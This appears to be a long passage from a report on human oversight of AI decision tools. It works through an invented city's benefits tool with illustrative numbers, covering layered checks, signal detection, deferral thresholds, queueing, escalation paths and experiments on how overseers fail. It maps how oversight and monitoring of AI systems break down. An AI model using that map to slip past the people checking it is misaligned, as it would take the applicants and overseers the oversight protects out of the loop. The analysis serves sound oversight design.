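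The analysis is also less precise than the handbook recommends. An engineer could turn "Caseworker approves erroneous Avola recommendation" into a requirement, because it names a controller, an action and a context. It is harder to derive a duty from "Citizen unable to contest Avola via complaints procedure", which describes an outcome without identifying who should have done what.

For the invented city, the EU database would require somewhat more information than the Dutch register did, because a public authority must enter a summary of its impact assessments instead of just answering yes. But if the city never counts the tool's errors, the assessments will have no error figures to summarize, and the register can't publish any, however well its designers choose the fields.

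The ombudsman's staff added the least to the maps, and they objected to the exercise. One said that their work was about "the human interest" and that a systems view was a completely different way of thinking. The other observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. De Troya and colleagues accept that system maps cannot tell the human story and are unlikely to address the concerns of the people affected. This is a real limit, because the table has the same entry, "denial of benefits eligibility", whether the person borrows from a friend or loses her home. But the two ways of working have more in common than the objection suggests, since one of the ombudsman's staff raised the problem of outdated data, which is where scenario A begins.

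### What an overseer needs

The diagram shows the caseworker as a box with a process model and some decision rules. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes risk reduction as the purpose of oversight and argues that a person in this role is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. It also compares these conditions with the version of the AI Act that was about to be adopted.

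| Condition | What it means | Place in the control loop | Closest provisions, according to Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The control action and the path that carries it out | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); Article 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible interventions | The process model and the feedback that updates it | Article 14(4)(a), (b) and (c); Article 26(2) |
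| Self-control | She can decide on any course open to her and follow it through | The functioning of the controller herself | Article 14(4)(b), (d) and (e) |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | The goal that the controller pursues | Little direct equivalent |

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an override that comes after the letter has gone out. Self-control can fail through no fault of the overseer, for instance when she is exhausted or when the job is so uneventful that a normal person's attention would wander.

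The first three conditions in the table are, on their account, also the conditions for moral responsibility. If the city denies a caseworker the time and information to judge a case, she is not morally responsible for the wrong refusal issued in her name. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseers that fits this view. Participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that they knew less, but it suggests that an overseer who loses her options may also lose confidence in her understanding of the situation.

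The word "sufficient" is a weakness in the definition. An overseer has sufficient knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so whether she meets the condition may become clear only after she has caught or missed the error. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions tool, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for certifying that oversight will work.

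For diagnosis, Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer. Training can support all four conditions. Time pressure reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. Accountability can help or hinder. A caseworker who has to explain her decisions may take more care, but if only overrides require a report, she may stop overriding. Scenario A of the Avola study involves the same pressure. The list comes from reasoning and earlier research, and they say that some of the links still need considerable empirical work.

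Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to secure from outside, because the law regulates actions and influences motives mainly through penalties. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on co-design workshops, concludes that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, although satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Caseworkers have such a conflict built into their job. They are supposed to guard against the tool while using it to get through 50 files a day, and every careful check makes that target harder to reach.

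Sterz and colleagues note that their definition also fits other roles, which matters in the slower loop. The manager who can suspend the benefits tool has causal power, but lacks epistemic access as long as nobody counts the errors that caseworkers miss. The provider could correct the tool and might know about the self-employed applicants, but it may not want to make the correction if doing so is expensive and the tool already meets its declared accuracy.

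## Models of layered checks, task allocation and escalation

Hazard analysis gives the city a list of ways oversight could fail, but not how often each failure would occur. Simple formal models then help by showing which quantities most affect the result. All the numbers given here for the benefits tool are illustrative and unmeasured, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic.

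### Layers that share a weakness

Suppose that all 50 of the day's wrong recommendations are refusals. The caseworkers catch 60 per cent of them, so 20 wrong refusals go out. Some applicants complain, and the city corrects half of the 20. The remaining 10 are the 20 per cent of errors (0.4 × 0.5) that get past both layers. Another layer that caught half of the errors reaching it would cut the number to five. On these figures, adding layers seems an easy way to make the system safer.

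The multiplication is valid only if complaints correct the errors caseworkers missed as reliably as they correct errors in general. Suppose the tool attaches an explanation to each recommendation, such as "income above the limit", and the city copies the explanation into the letter. A misleading explanation may lead the caseworker not to open the payslips and the applicant to assume that the city did the sum correctly. Complaints might then correct only 4 of the 20 errors, leaving 16 wrong refusals.

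Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards. In this example, 20 of the 50 errors are plain and 30 come with a misleading explanation. The caseworkers catch all 20 plain errors and 10 of the other 30. Complaints alone would correct 25 of the 50 errors, 19 of them plain and 6 misleading. But because the caseworkers have already removed the plain errors, only misleading ones reach the complaints stage, where the city corrects one in five.

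If the city tested each layer separately on all 50 errors, it would find that caseworkers catch 60 per cent and complaints correct half, as in the favourable case. It would have to follow the same files through both layers to discover that 16 errors remain.

An outdated income record or a badly designed course can link layers in the same way. Layers can also weaken each other without sharing any information. For example, a caseworker who knows that applicants can appeal may check less carefully. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found a related risk when they applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring process with two designated overseers. Each overseer could leave the responsibility to the other.

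The remedy is to give each layer its own source of information. If the letter listed the income figure and the months it covered, the applicant could compare them with her payslips, whatever explanation the tool gave. Some errors would still go unnoticed, because people who wrongly receive money rarely complain.

### Catching errors without adding new ones

A caseworker who catches 60 per cent of wrong recommendations may also overturn correct ones, so her catch rate measures only part of her performance. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer looks for signs that something is wrong and gathers evidence until she has enough to intervene.

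A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations she overturns, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right ones she overturns. Both depend on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and on her criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she overturns one. If her manager tells her to be more suspicious, she lowers her criterion and both rates go up. Better information or more time can raise her sensitivity, so she catches more errors without raising more false alarms.

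With a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, she makes the office worse:

| Illustrative figures per 1,000 recommendations | Tool wrong in 5% of cases | Tool wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 20 | 4 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after oversight | 115 | 103 |
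| Share of overrides that are correct | 24% | 6% |

Overriding more than doubles the number of errors with the first tool and raises it tenfold with the better one, because the 10 per cent false-alarm rate applies to the 950 or 990 files the tool got right, while the hit rate applies only to the 50 or 10 it got wrong. Overriding reduces errors only if the tool's error rate exceeds the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and hit rates. Here that threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 14 per cent. A more accurate tool is therefore harder for a person to improve on by overruling it.

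A stricter criterion would help only a little. In the standard model, the evidence follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another of equal width for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. For rates of 60 and 10 per cent, d′ is about 1.5. At that sensitivity, caseworkers using the best possible criterion would overturn about 10 files in 1,000. They would catch six errors and add three, leaving 47 errors instead of 50. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a city that considers a wrong refusal much worse than a wrong grant would want its caseworkers to override refusals more readily.

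It often makes sense for a caseworker's doubt to lead to a second look before anyone overrides, because errors are more common among the doubted files. The caseworkers doubt 125 files, of which 30 are wrong. That is 24 per cent, against 5 per cent in the whole pile. Suppose a second caseworker, with the same hit and false-alarm rates and independent judgement, examines all 125, and the city overrides only if both agree. She confirms 18 of the 30 real errors and about 10 of the 95 false alarms, which leaves about 42 errors in the whole pile, including the files wrongly overridden. If calling the applicant raises her hit rate to 90 per cent and lowers her false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, about 25 remain.

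Tools can also raise sensitivity. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked court cases with and without an AI assistant that supplied citations. With the assistant, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher and reviews took about a quarter less time. For one group of serious defects, reviewers rejected nine points more of the invalid cases and accepted nine points more of the valid ones. A change of criterion alone would have improved one figure and worsened the other. However, these reviewers were using AI to check documents rather than checking an AI system's decisions.

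Signal detection also assumes that someone can establish which recommendations were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a system selects 30 per cent of female and 40 per cent of male job candidates. With ten candidates of each sex, the difference is one person. An overseer can see the numbers, but she or her supervisor may have discretion to decide whether they are unfair, and it is unclear whether the provider's definition of unfairness binds her. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate her hit rate. Benefit law settles whether a recommendation was wrong in more cases, though probably not in all of them.

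### When a file is worth a review

The city could save time by sending caseworkers only the doubtful files. The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer goes back at least to 1970 (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, 2021). That year, C. K. Chow published what is now the standard rule. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is no higher than 1 − c (*Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, 2023). For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, it answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, answers no if it is below 20 per cent, and otherwise declines (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

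In the benefits office, suppose a wrongful denial costs 2,000 euros, a review costs 30 euros, and reviews catch 60 per cent of errors. Reviewing a refusal with error probability p then saves an average of p × 0.6 × 2,000, or 1,200p euros, which exceeds the cost of the review when p is above 2.5 per cent. If reviews caught every error, c would be 30 ÷ 2,000, and the threshold would be 1.5 per cent.

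If a tool recommends 1,000 refusals and 50 are wrong, reviewing all 1,000 saves 60,000 euros in wrongful denials and costs 30,000. If the tool can separate 400 refusals with an 11 per cent chance of error from 600 with a 1 per cent chance, reviewing only the 400 saves 52,800 euros and costs 12,000. The net gain rises from 30,000 to 40,800 euros, but no caseworker opens the other 600 files, so the tool is the only check on them and six wrong refusals are missed.

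Chow's rule considers only the model's uncertainty, while learning to defer also considers whether the person would do better. If the tool's confidence is low because a payslip is illegible, the caseworker may not do any better, and handing her the file gains nothing. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this work to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who treated the predictor and the rule for handing over cases as one joint problem. One method trains a second model to predict human errors and compares the two models' confidence. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) cites a proof that finding the best linear classifier and deferral rule together is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper itself focuses on tuning simple thresholds.

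The 2.5 per cent figure omits several things, starting with false overrides. Suppose reviewers overturn 10 per cent of correct refusals, and each mistake costs the city 500 euros in benefit paid to someone who is not entitled to it. If p is the chance that a refusal is wrong, review then pays only if 1,200p − 50(1 − p) exceeds 30, which requires p to be above 6.4 per cent. At an average of 5 per cent, blanket review would no longer be worthwhile.

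The calculation also depends on a reliable p. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 2 per cent of the files given a 2 per cent chance of error are wrong. Suppose 400 refusals have that score and eight are wrong, so the tool is perfectly calibrated on average. If all eight errors concern the 100 self-employed applicants in the group, the real chance of error for those applicants is 8 per cent. But none of their files go to review, because their score is below the 2.5 per cent threshold.

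Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Hendrickx and colleagues also say that separate thresholds are useful when scores vary in reliability, but require more data and computation. The problem persists in current medical AI. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues that uneven calibration makes abstention harmful for under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small.

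Confidence scores can also fail when a case is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish such novel cases from ambiguous ones, in which the available information does not settle the answer or the model is too simple to find it. For example, after a change in the law, the tool might be confidently wrong about a new type of applicant. A separate filter that compares each file with the training data could catch some of these cases.

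The city pays the 30 euros, but the applicant bears most of the 2,000. If the city counted only its own costs, it might put a wrongful denial at 200 euros, which would raise the threshold to 25 per cent.

### Deferral tested on people

So far the reviewer's hit rate has been fixed. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that rate depends on which cases a model sends her.

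In one study, researchers first ran three deferral methods on existing datasets. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3 per cent of the training images. When the methods passed roughly a tenth of all cases to a reviewer, they passed on between 38 and 48 per cent of the rare ones. The mix of cases a reviewer sees can therefore be very different from the mix that comes in.

The analysis covered 226 of the people recruited online. Each participant classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, all of which a deferral method had handed over to humans. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds, another saw 90 per cent smooth images, and a third saw 90 per cent non-smooth. Nobody received feedback. Participants classified 72 per cent of smooth images correctly in the balanced group, but 62 per cent when smooth images dominated. Raw accuracy over all images was 75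 per cent in the balanced group and 65 and 66 per cent in the other two. The mix alone had no significant effect in the statistical model, because accuracy fell only for whichever kind dominated.

This differs from airport screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and, after a long run of identical answers, switched when they should not have. Their exploratory analysis fits this explanation, but they do not consider it conclusive. By analogy, a caseworker who has reversed ten refusals in a row might doubt herself and confirm the eleventh. The city could warn reviewers that the mix is uneven, which Pesenti and colleagues suggest but did not test.

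A task involving galaxies is very different from work on housing benefit, and the participants were laypeople working for a small fee, with no files to consult and no colleague to ask. The result is still a reason to distrust any calculation that applies a hit rate measured on ordinary files to escalated ones.

Pesenti and colleagues also summarise two earlier tests. Hemmer and colleagues found in 2023 that people could feel more capable and more satisfied when they handled cases a model had deferred to them than when they handled randomly chosen ones. Bondi and colleagues found in 2022 that showing people the model's prediction on a deferred case anchored their judgement, an effect similar to the automation bias measured in experiments on overseers. To prevent this, the benefits office could hide the recommendation from the second reviewer.

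### Queues and tired reviewers

Reviewers must take a second look at 125 files a day. At nine minutes a file, three reviewers can handle 20 files an hour. The simplest queueing model treats the three reviewers as a single desk, where files arrive at random and reviews vary in length. The mean time a file spends at the desk, including waiting, is then one hour divided by the difference between hourly capacity and hourly arrivals.

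Over a day of seven and a half hours, about 17 files arrive an hour, and each spends an average of 18 minutes at the desk. The average rises to 30 minutes at 18 files an hour and to an hour at 19, and at 20 the queue has no stable length. Going from 17 to 19 an hour adds only about 18 files a day but more than triples the average time. A more exact formula for three separate reviewers gives about 33 minutes at 18 arrivals an hour and 63 at 19, so the simplification changes the results little. Phone calls to applicants have a much larger effect. If a review with a call takes 20 minutes, three reviewers can handle only nine of the 17 files that arrive each hour, and the city needs at least six reviewers.

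Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, include queueing delay in the escalation threshold. In their model, escalating a case is worthwhile if the expected cost of an automated error is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay that one more case causes for the rest. If that delay costs 20 euros, the benefits threshold rises from 2.5 per cent to 50 ÷ 1,200, or about 4.2 per cent. The threshold rises as the backlog grows. This minimises total cost, but applicants whose files arrive on a busy day get less protection than those whose files arrive on a quiet day, which a public authority would find hard to defend.

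Their model also covers periods when the automated system becomes less reliable. The threshold should then fall so that people review more, provided that the extra errors would do more harm than the extra congestion. But reviewers are busiest at these times. If the benefits tool deteriorated and the daily flags rose from 125 to 165, reviewers would receive 22 files an hour but could handle only 20, and the backlog would grow by 15 files a day. Wang and Rachev prove that if the reviews needed to stay within a safety limit exceed the reviewers' long-run capacity, every policy either breaks the limit or lets the queue grow without end. The city would then have to hire reviewers or put fewer applications through the tool.

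Wang and Rachev leave out reviewers' mistakes, so in their model a long queue causes delays but doesn't reduce accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as improving with practice and then declining with fatigue, and its method gives cases back to the AI once the person is too tired. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. The method was developed on simulated reviewers whose performance follows curves based on psychological principles, so its usefulness for real staff is still uncertain.

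### Dividing the work between tool and caseworker

A threshold divides files between the tool and the caseworkers. The city can also divide the work within each file, which researchers call function allocation. The usual starting point is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four functions, each of which a designer can automate to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic.

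| Function | In the benefits office | A possible allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting payslips and official records | The tool fetches the records and displays their dates |
| Information analysis | Working out the income that counts | The tool calculates and shows each step |
| Decision and action selection | Granting or refusing | The tool decides clear grants; a caseworker decides the rest without seeing a recommendation |
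| Action implementation | Paying, or sending the letter | The software does both, but holds a refusal while a query is open |

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a task allocation primarily by how it affects people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. Reliability, the consequences of wrong decisions and the ease of integrating the system come second. They put these effects on people first because automation changes human work as well as replacing it.

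The allocation in the table gives caseworkers more time per application. If the tool grants 700 of the 1,000 daily applications, the 20 caseworkers have 30 minutes for each of the remaining 300, instead of nine. They also decide without a recommendation, so they keep their skills and can't complacently accept the tool's advice. But nobody checks the tool's grants, so wrong ones go through. The caseworkers also see an unrepresentative set of applicants, which may affect their judgement as it did in the galaxy experiment.

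Such an allocation can change during the day. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) discusses systems that move tasks between people and machines as conditions change, and notes that people have extra work if they must reallocate the tasks themselves. A manager with a growing backlog would be deciding on the threshold when she has the least time to think about it, so the city should set the rule beforehand.

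Researchers dispute how well the four functions predict behaviour. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial tasks to the problems of real workplaces. The table is best used as a design checklist. It also doesn't specify who has the authority to make decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that in teams of AI research agents, role labels such as "planner" or "critic" may leave decision rights unspecified. The label "reviewer" has the same problem in a benefits office if nobody has said whether the reviewer can stop a letter.

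### Specifying an escalation path

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a real-time layer for individual outputs, a systemic layer for the AI system's design and performance, and a compliance layer for legal and contractual duties. An overseer who finds a risk she cannot handle flags it to another layer, which helps only if someone there is required to respond.

*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a more detailed mechanism for software that writes medication instructions for patients. Automated checks look for poor readability and for contradictions with the prescribed dose. If a text fails, or the uncertainty is high, the software cannot release it until a person has reviewed it. A log records what triggered the review, which passage was affected and which role must resolve it, and supervisors use the results to adjust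 the thresholds. No user study has tested the design yet. It sets no deadline for the reviewer and has no rule for what happens if nobody reviews the text.

For the benefits tool, a full specification would have five elements for each kind of problem. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Element | One doubtful refusal | A recurring error | A general rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A caseworker doubts the refusal, or its estimated chance of error is above the threshold | Three overrides for the same reason in a week, anywhere in the office | 20 or more wrong recommendations in the week's blind sample of 250 files |
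| Recipient | The review desk | The manager in charge of the tool, or a named deputy, with a copy to the provider | The same manager and the head of department |
| Deadline | Two working days | Five working days | The end of the day |
| Authority to stop | The reviewer can hold the letter | The manager can take the affected applicants off the tool | Either can suspend the tool's refusals |
| Default if nobody answers | The letter stays on hold, and after five days the city pays provisionally | Caseworkers decide the affected cases by hand | The tool's refusals stop the next morning |

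A trigger has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose the second caseworkers who decide the blind sample are always right, the sample covers 50 files a day, and the city wants to know whether the tool's error rate has doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. If the city reacts to five or more errors in a day, it will raise a false alarm on about one normal day in ten and miss the doubling on more than four days in ten. If it waits for 20 errors in a week's 250 files, it will raise a false alarm in only about 3 per cent of normal weeks and detect the doubling in about 88 per cent of weeks with the doubled rate. However, waiting can allow up to a week of extra wrong refusals.

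The person who receives an alarm should have the authority to stop the system. If a manager who receives one has to ask the head of department, who then has to ask the legal office, each step adds a delay and another person who may not answer. Inquiries into failures describe warnings that stalled this way.

The default determines who loses out when a query goes unanswered. If the letter goes out anyway, the applicant suffers the consequences of the overload at the review desk. If the letter is held indefinitely, she still has no money, and her application goes past its deadline. Provisional payment shifts the cost to the city, which is also the only party that can hire more reviewers. The city will sometimes pay people who have no claim and fail to recover the money.

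The office also has to be able to carry out the default. If the whole tool stopped and a decision by hand took 30 minutes, the 20 caseworkers could decide 300 applications a day, and 700 more would pile up daily. Managers would be under pressure to switch the tool back on before anyone had repaired it. If only its refusals stopped, about 300 applications a day would need a decision by hand. That would take all of the caseworkers' time, leaving none for the blind sample, so even this default requires some staff in reserve.

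## Experiments on overseers and their interfaces

The calculations for the benefits office assumed a caseworker who catches 60 per cent of the tool's errors. Lawmakers who rely on human oversight make a similar assumption, usually without a figure. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption, and that oversight rules therefore make faulty tools look acceptable. He defines human oversight as the judgement a person makes when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is the caseworker's job in the example.

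### Green's two objections

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers on American risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He then compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms.

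An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct at three times the actual rate. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Policies that call for meaningful oversight expect overseers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that explanations or instructions help them do so.

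He also expects trouble more generally, because checking an algorithm's predictions is harder than making predictions. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

Green's second objection concerns legitimacy. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless unless it changes some decisions, in which case it raises the concerns the court had set aside. Oversight also shifts blame to people lower in the organisation. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, their chief blamed "a horrible investigation",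 although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A city could likewise answer a complaint about the benefits tool by blaming the caseworker who signed the refusal.

The two objections need different evidence. Experiments can test whether people catch errors, but whether oversight rules help faulty tools win approval is a political question. Green supports his answer with cases, which can't show what the authorities would have done without such rules. "Unreliable" also covers a wide range of performance. A caseworker who misses 40 per cent of the errors is unreliable, but applicants are still better off with her if she rarely overturns correct recommendations. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

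### Checking the overseers

Green wants institutions to do most of what the policies now expect of individuals. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned form of human oversight works. It would then publish the justification and could use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human monitors only where they have been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand.

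The city would have to test the benefits tool with caseworkers on files whose correct outcome it knew, and present the results to the council. But there would be no evidence about months of routine use before adoption, so the council would have to decide based on a short test, or approve a limited trial and vote again.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute also starts from the problem that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that people can trust a government partly because its institutions are built on distrust of those in office. He derives six principles for oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In the benefits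 office, a caseworker could have to give reasons for her decisions, her assignment as overseer could expire unless the city renews it, and two people could decide the hard cases. A separate office might handle complaints, applicants could go to court, and the city would publish its results.

Green's review takes place mainly before a city adopts a system, while Laux's principles would continue to constrain overseers at work, so a city could use both. But Laux argues from theory, and each of his safeguards needs staff. How many of these measures a city needs depends on how badly overseers perform without them.

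### When a person and an AI decide together

The broadest early evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. They lost accuracy in decision tasks but gained in content-creation tasks. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better, it did better than either.

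Comparing a person and a tool working together with the better of the two alone is a demanding test. Suppose a caseworker alone decides 85 per cent of files correctly, the tool alone 95 per cent, and the two together 92 per cent. The combination is three points worse than the tool but seven points better than the caseworker. A city deciding whether to buy the tool will look at the seven-point gain, while one deciding whether to remove its caseworkers will look at the three-point shortfall and at reasons other than accuracy for keeping them.

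The average loss may also depend on when researchers ran the experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed only studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect. Later experiments have looked more closely at which errors people correct and which they add.

### Professionals and a discriminatory tool

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals correct discriminatory recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both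 and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

In 2023, researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant acted as an employer or a lender and chose between two applicants 12 times. One group of 460 had no AI, 474 people saw grades from a fair AI tool, and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

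The professionals followed the grades only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the fair tool no more than the generic one. The grades still changed the pattern of discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair tool, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic tool, they discriminated against women and Italians.

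Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either tool throughout. They seem to have followed the tools too little to benefit from their accuracy, but enough to adopt some of their bias. The researchers also conclude that people overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences. However, those preferences influenced choices as much without a tool as with either one, so the experiment does not show that AI made this problem worse.

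EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This supports Green, with a reservation about the incentives. The researchers paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and paid them nothing for being fair. The generic models were also more accurate on the researchers' measure, at about 91 per cent compared with 85 per cent for the fair models. Participants who corrected the discrimination could therefore expect to earn less. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. A city that pays its caseworkers by the file and never defines a discriminatory pattern would create similar conditions.

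### Pathologists under time pressure

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the benefits office, because each case had a reference answer. Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates for the same images with an AI system that displayed its own estimate, an explanation and the cells it had detected. About half of its detections were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

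The researchers measured automation bias by counting the correct judgements that experts reversed after wrong advice from the AI. A judgement was correct if it put the share of tumour cells in the tissue on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. They measured anchoring, the tendency to move an estimate towards a number one has seen, by calculating how much weight the expert's final estimate gave to their first estimate and to the AI's.

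| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements reversed after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversed cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

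The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but the result looks less favourable at the 25 per cent threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide these 38 cases by all 560 assessments to report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. The rate would be higher if they had divided by the cases in which the expert was at first right and the AI wrong, since the bias could appear only in those cases.

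The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. When people estimate the same image twice, their two estimates sometimes fall on different sides of a threshold, and no group repeated the task without assistance. All the experts also worked unaided first, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

The anchoring result is also ambiguous. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 would typically end up a little below 30. If the AI were as accurate as the expert and made independent errors, this would be sensible, because averaging two such estimates reduces the error. The bias is in giving weight to bad advice. In a supplementary analysis, the experts gave less weight to inaccurate estimates but did not disregard them. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI. They did not follow it into error more often, but when they did, they ended up further from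 the truth. For the nine-minute file, this suggests that a tighter target could make mistakes worse even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

### Checking a language model's answers

Recchia and colleagues tested laypeople on judging answers in subjects they did not know. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to a language model and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right. When the researchers asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

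The conversations raised people's accuracy from about 56 per cent to about 70 per cent, still significantly below the 75 per cent they would have reached by always accepting the model's direct answer. They showed some discernment, moving less towards that answer when it was wrong. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

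The second experiment allowed much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each checked 48 answers from GPT-4, of which 75 per cent were again correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that might help them verify the answer. Freelancers with the list were 73 per cent accurate and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

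Twenty minutes of checking therefore produced about the same accuracy as accepting every answer. People with no background in surgery or Lojban may not recognise a refutation when they find one. Caseworkers have an advantage over these participants because they know benefit law, but that advantage shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. The models they tested themselves date from 2023, and newer ones may produce fewer of the contradictions that helped participants in the first experiment.

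### Judging first, explanations and confidence

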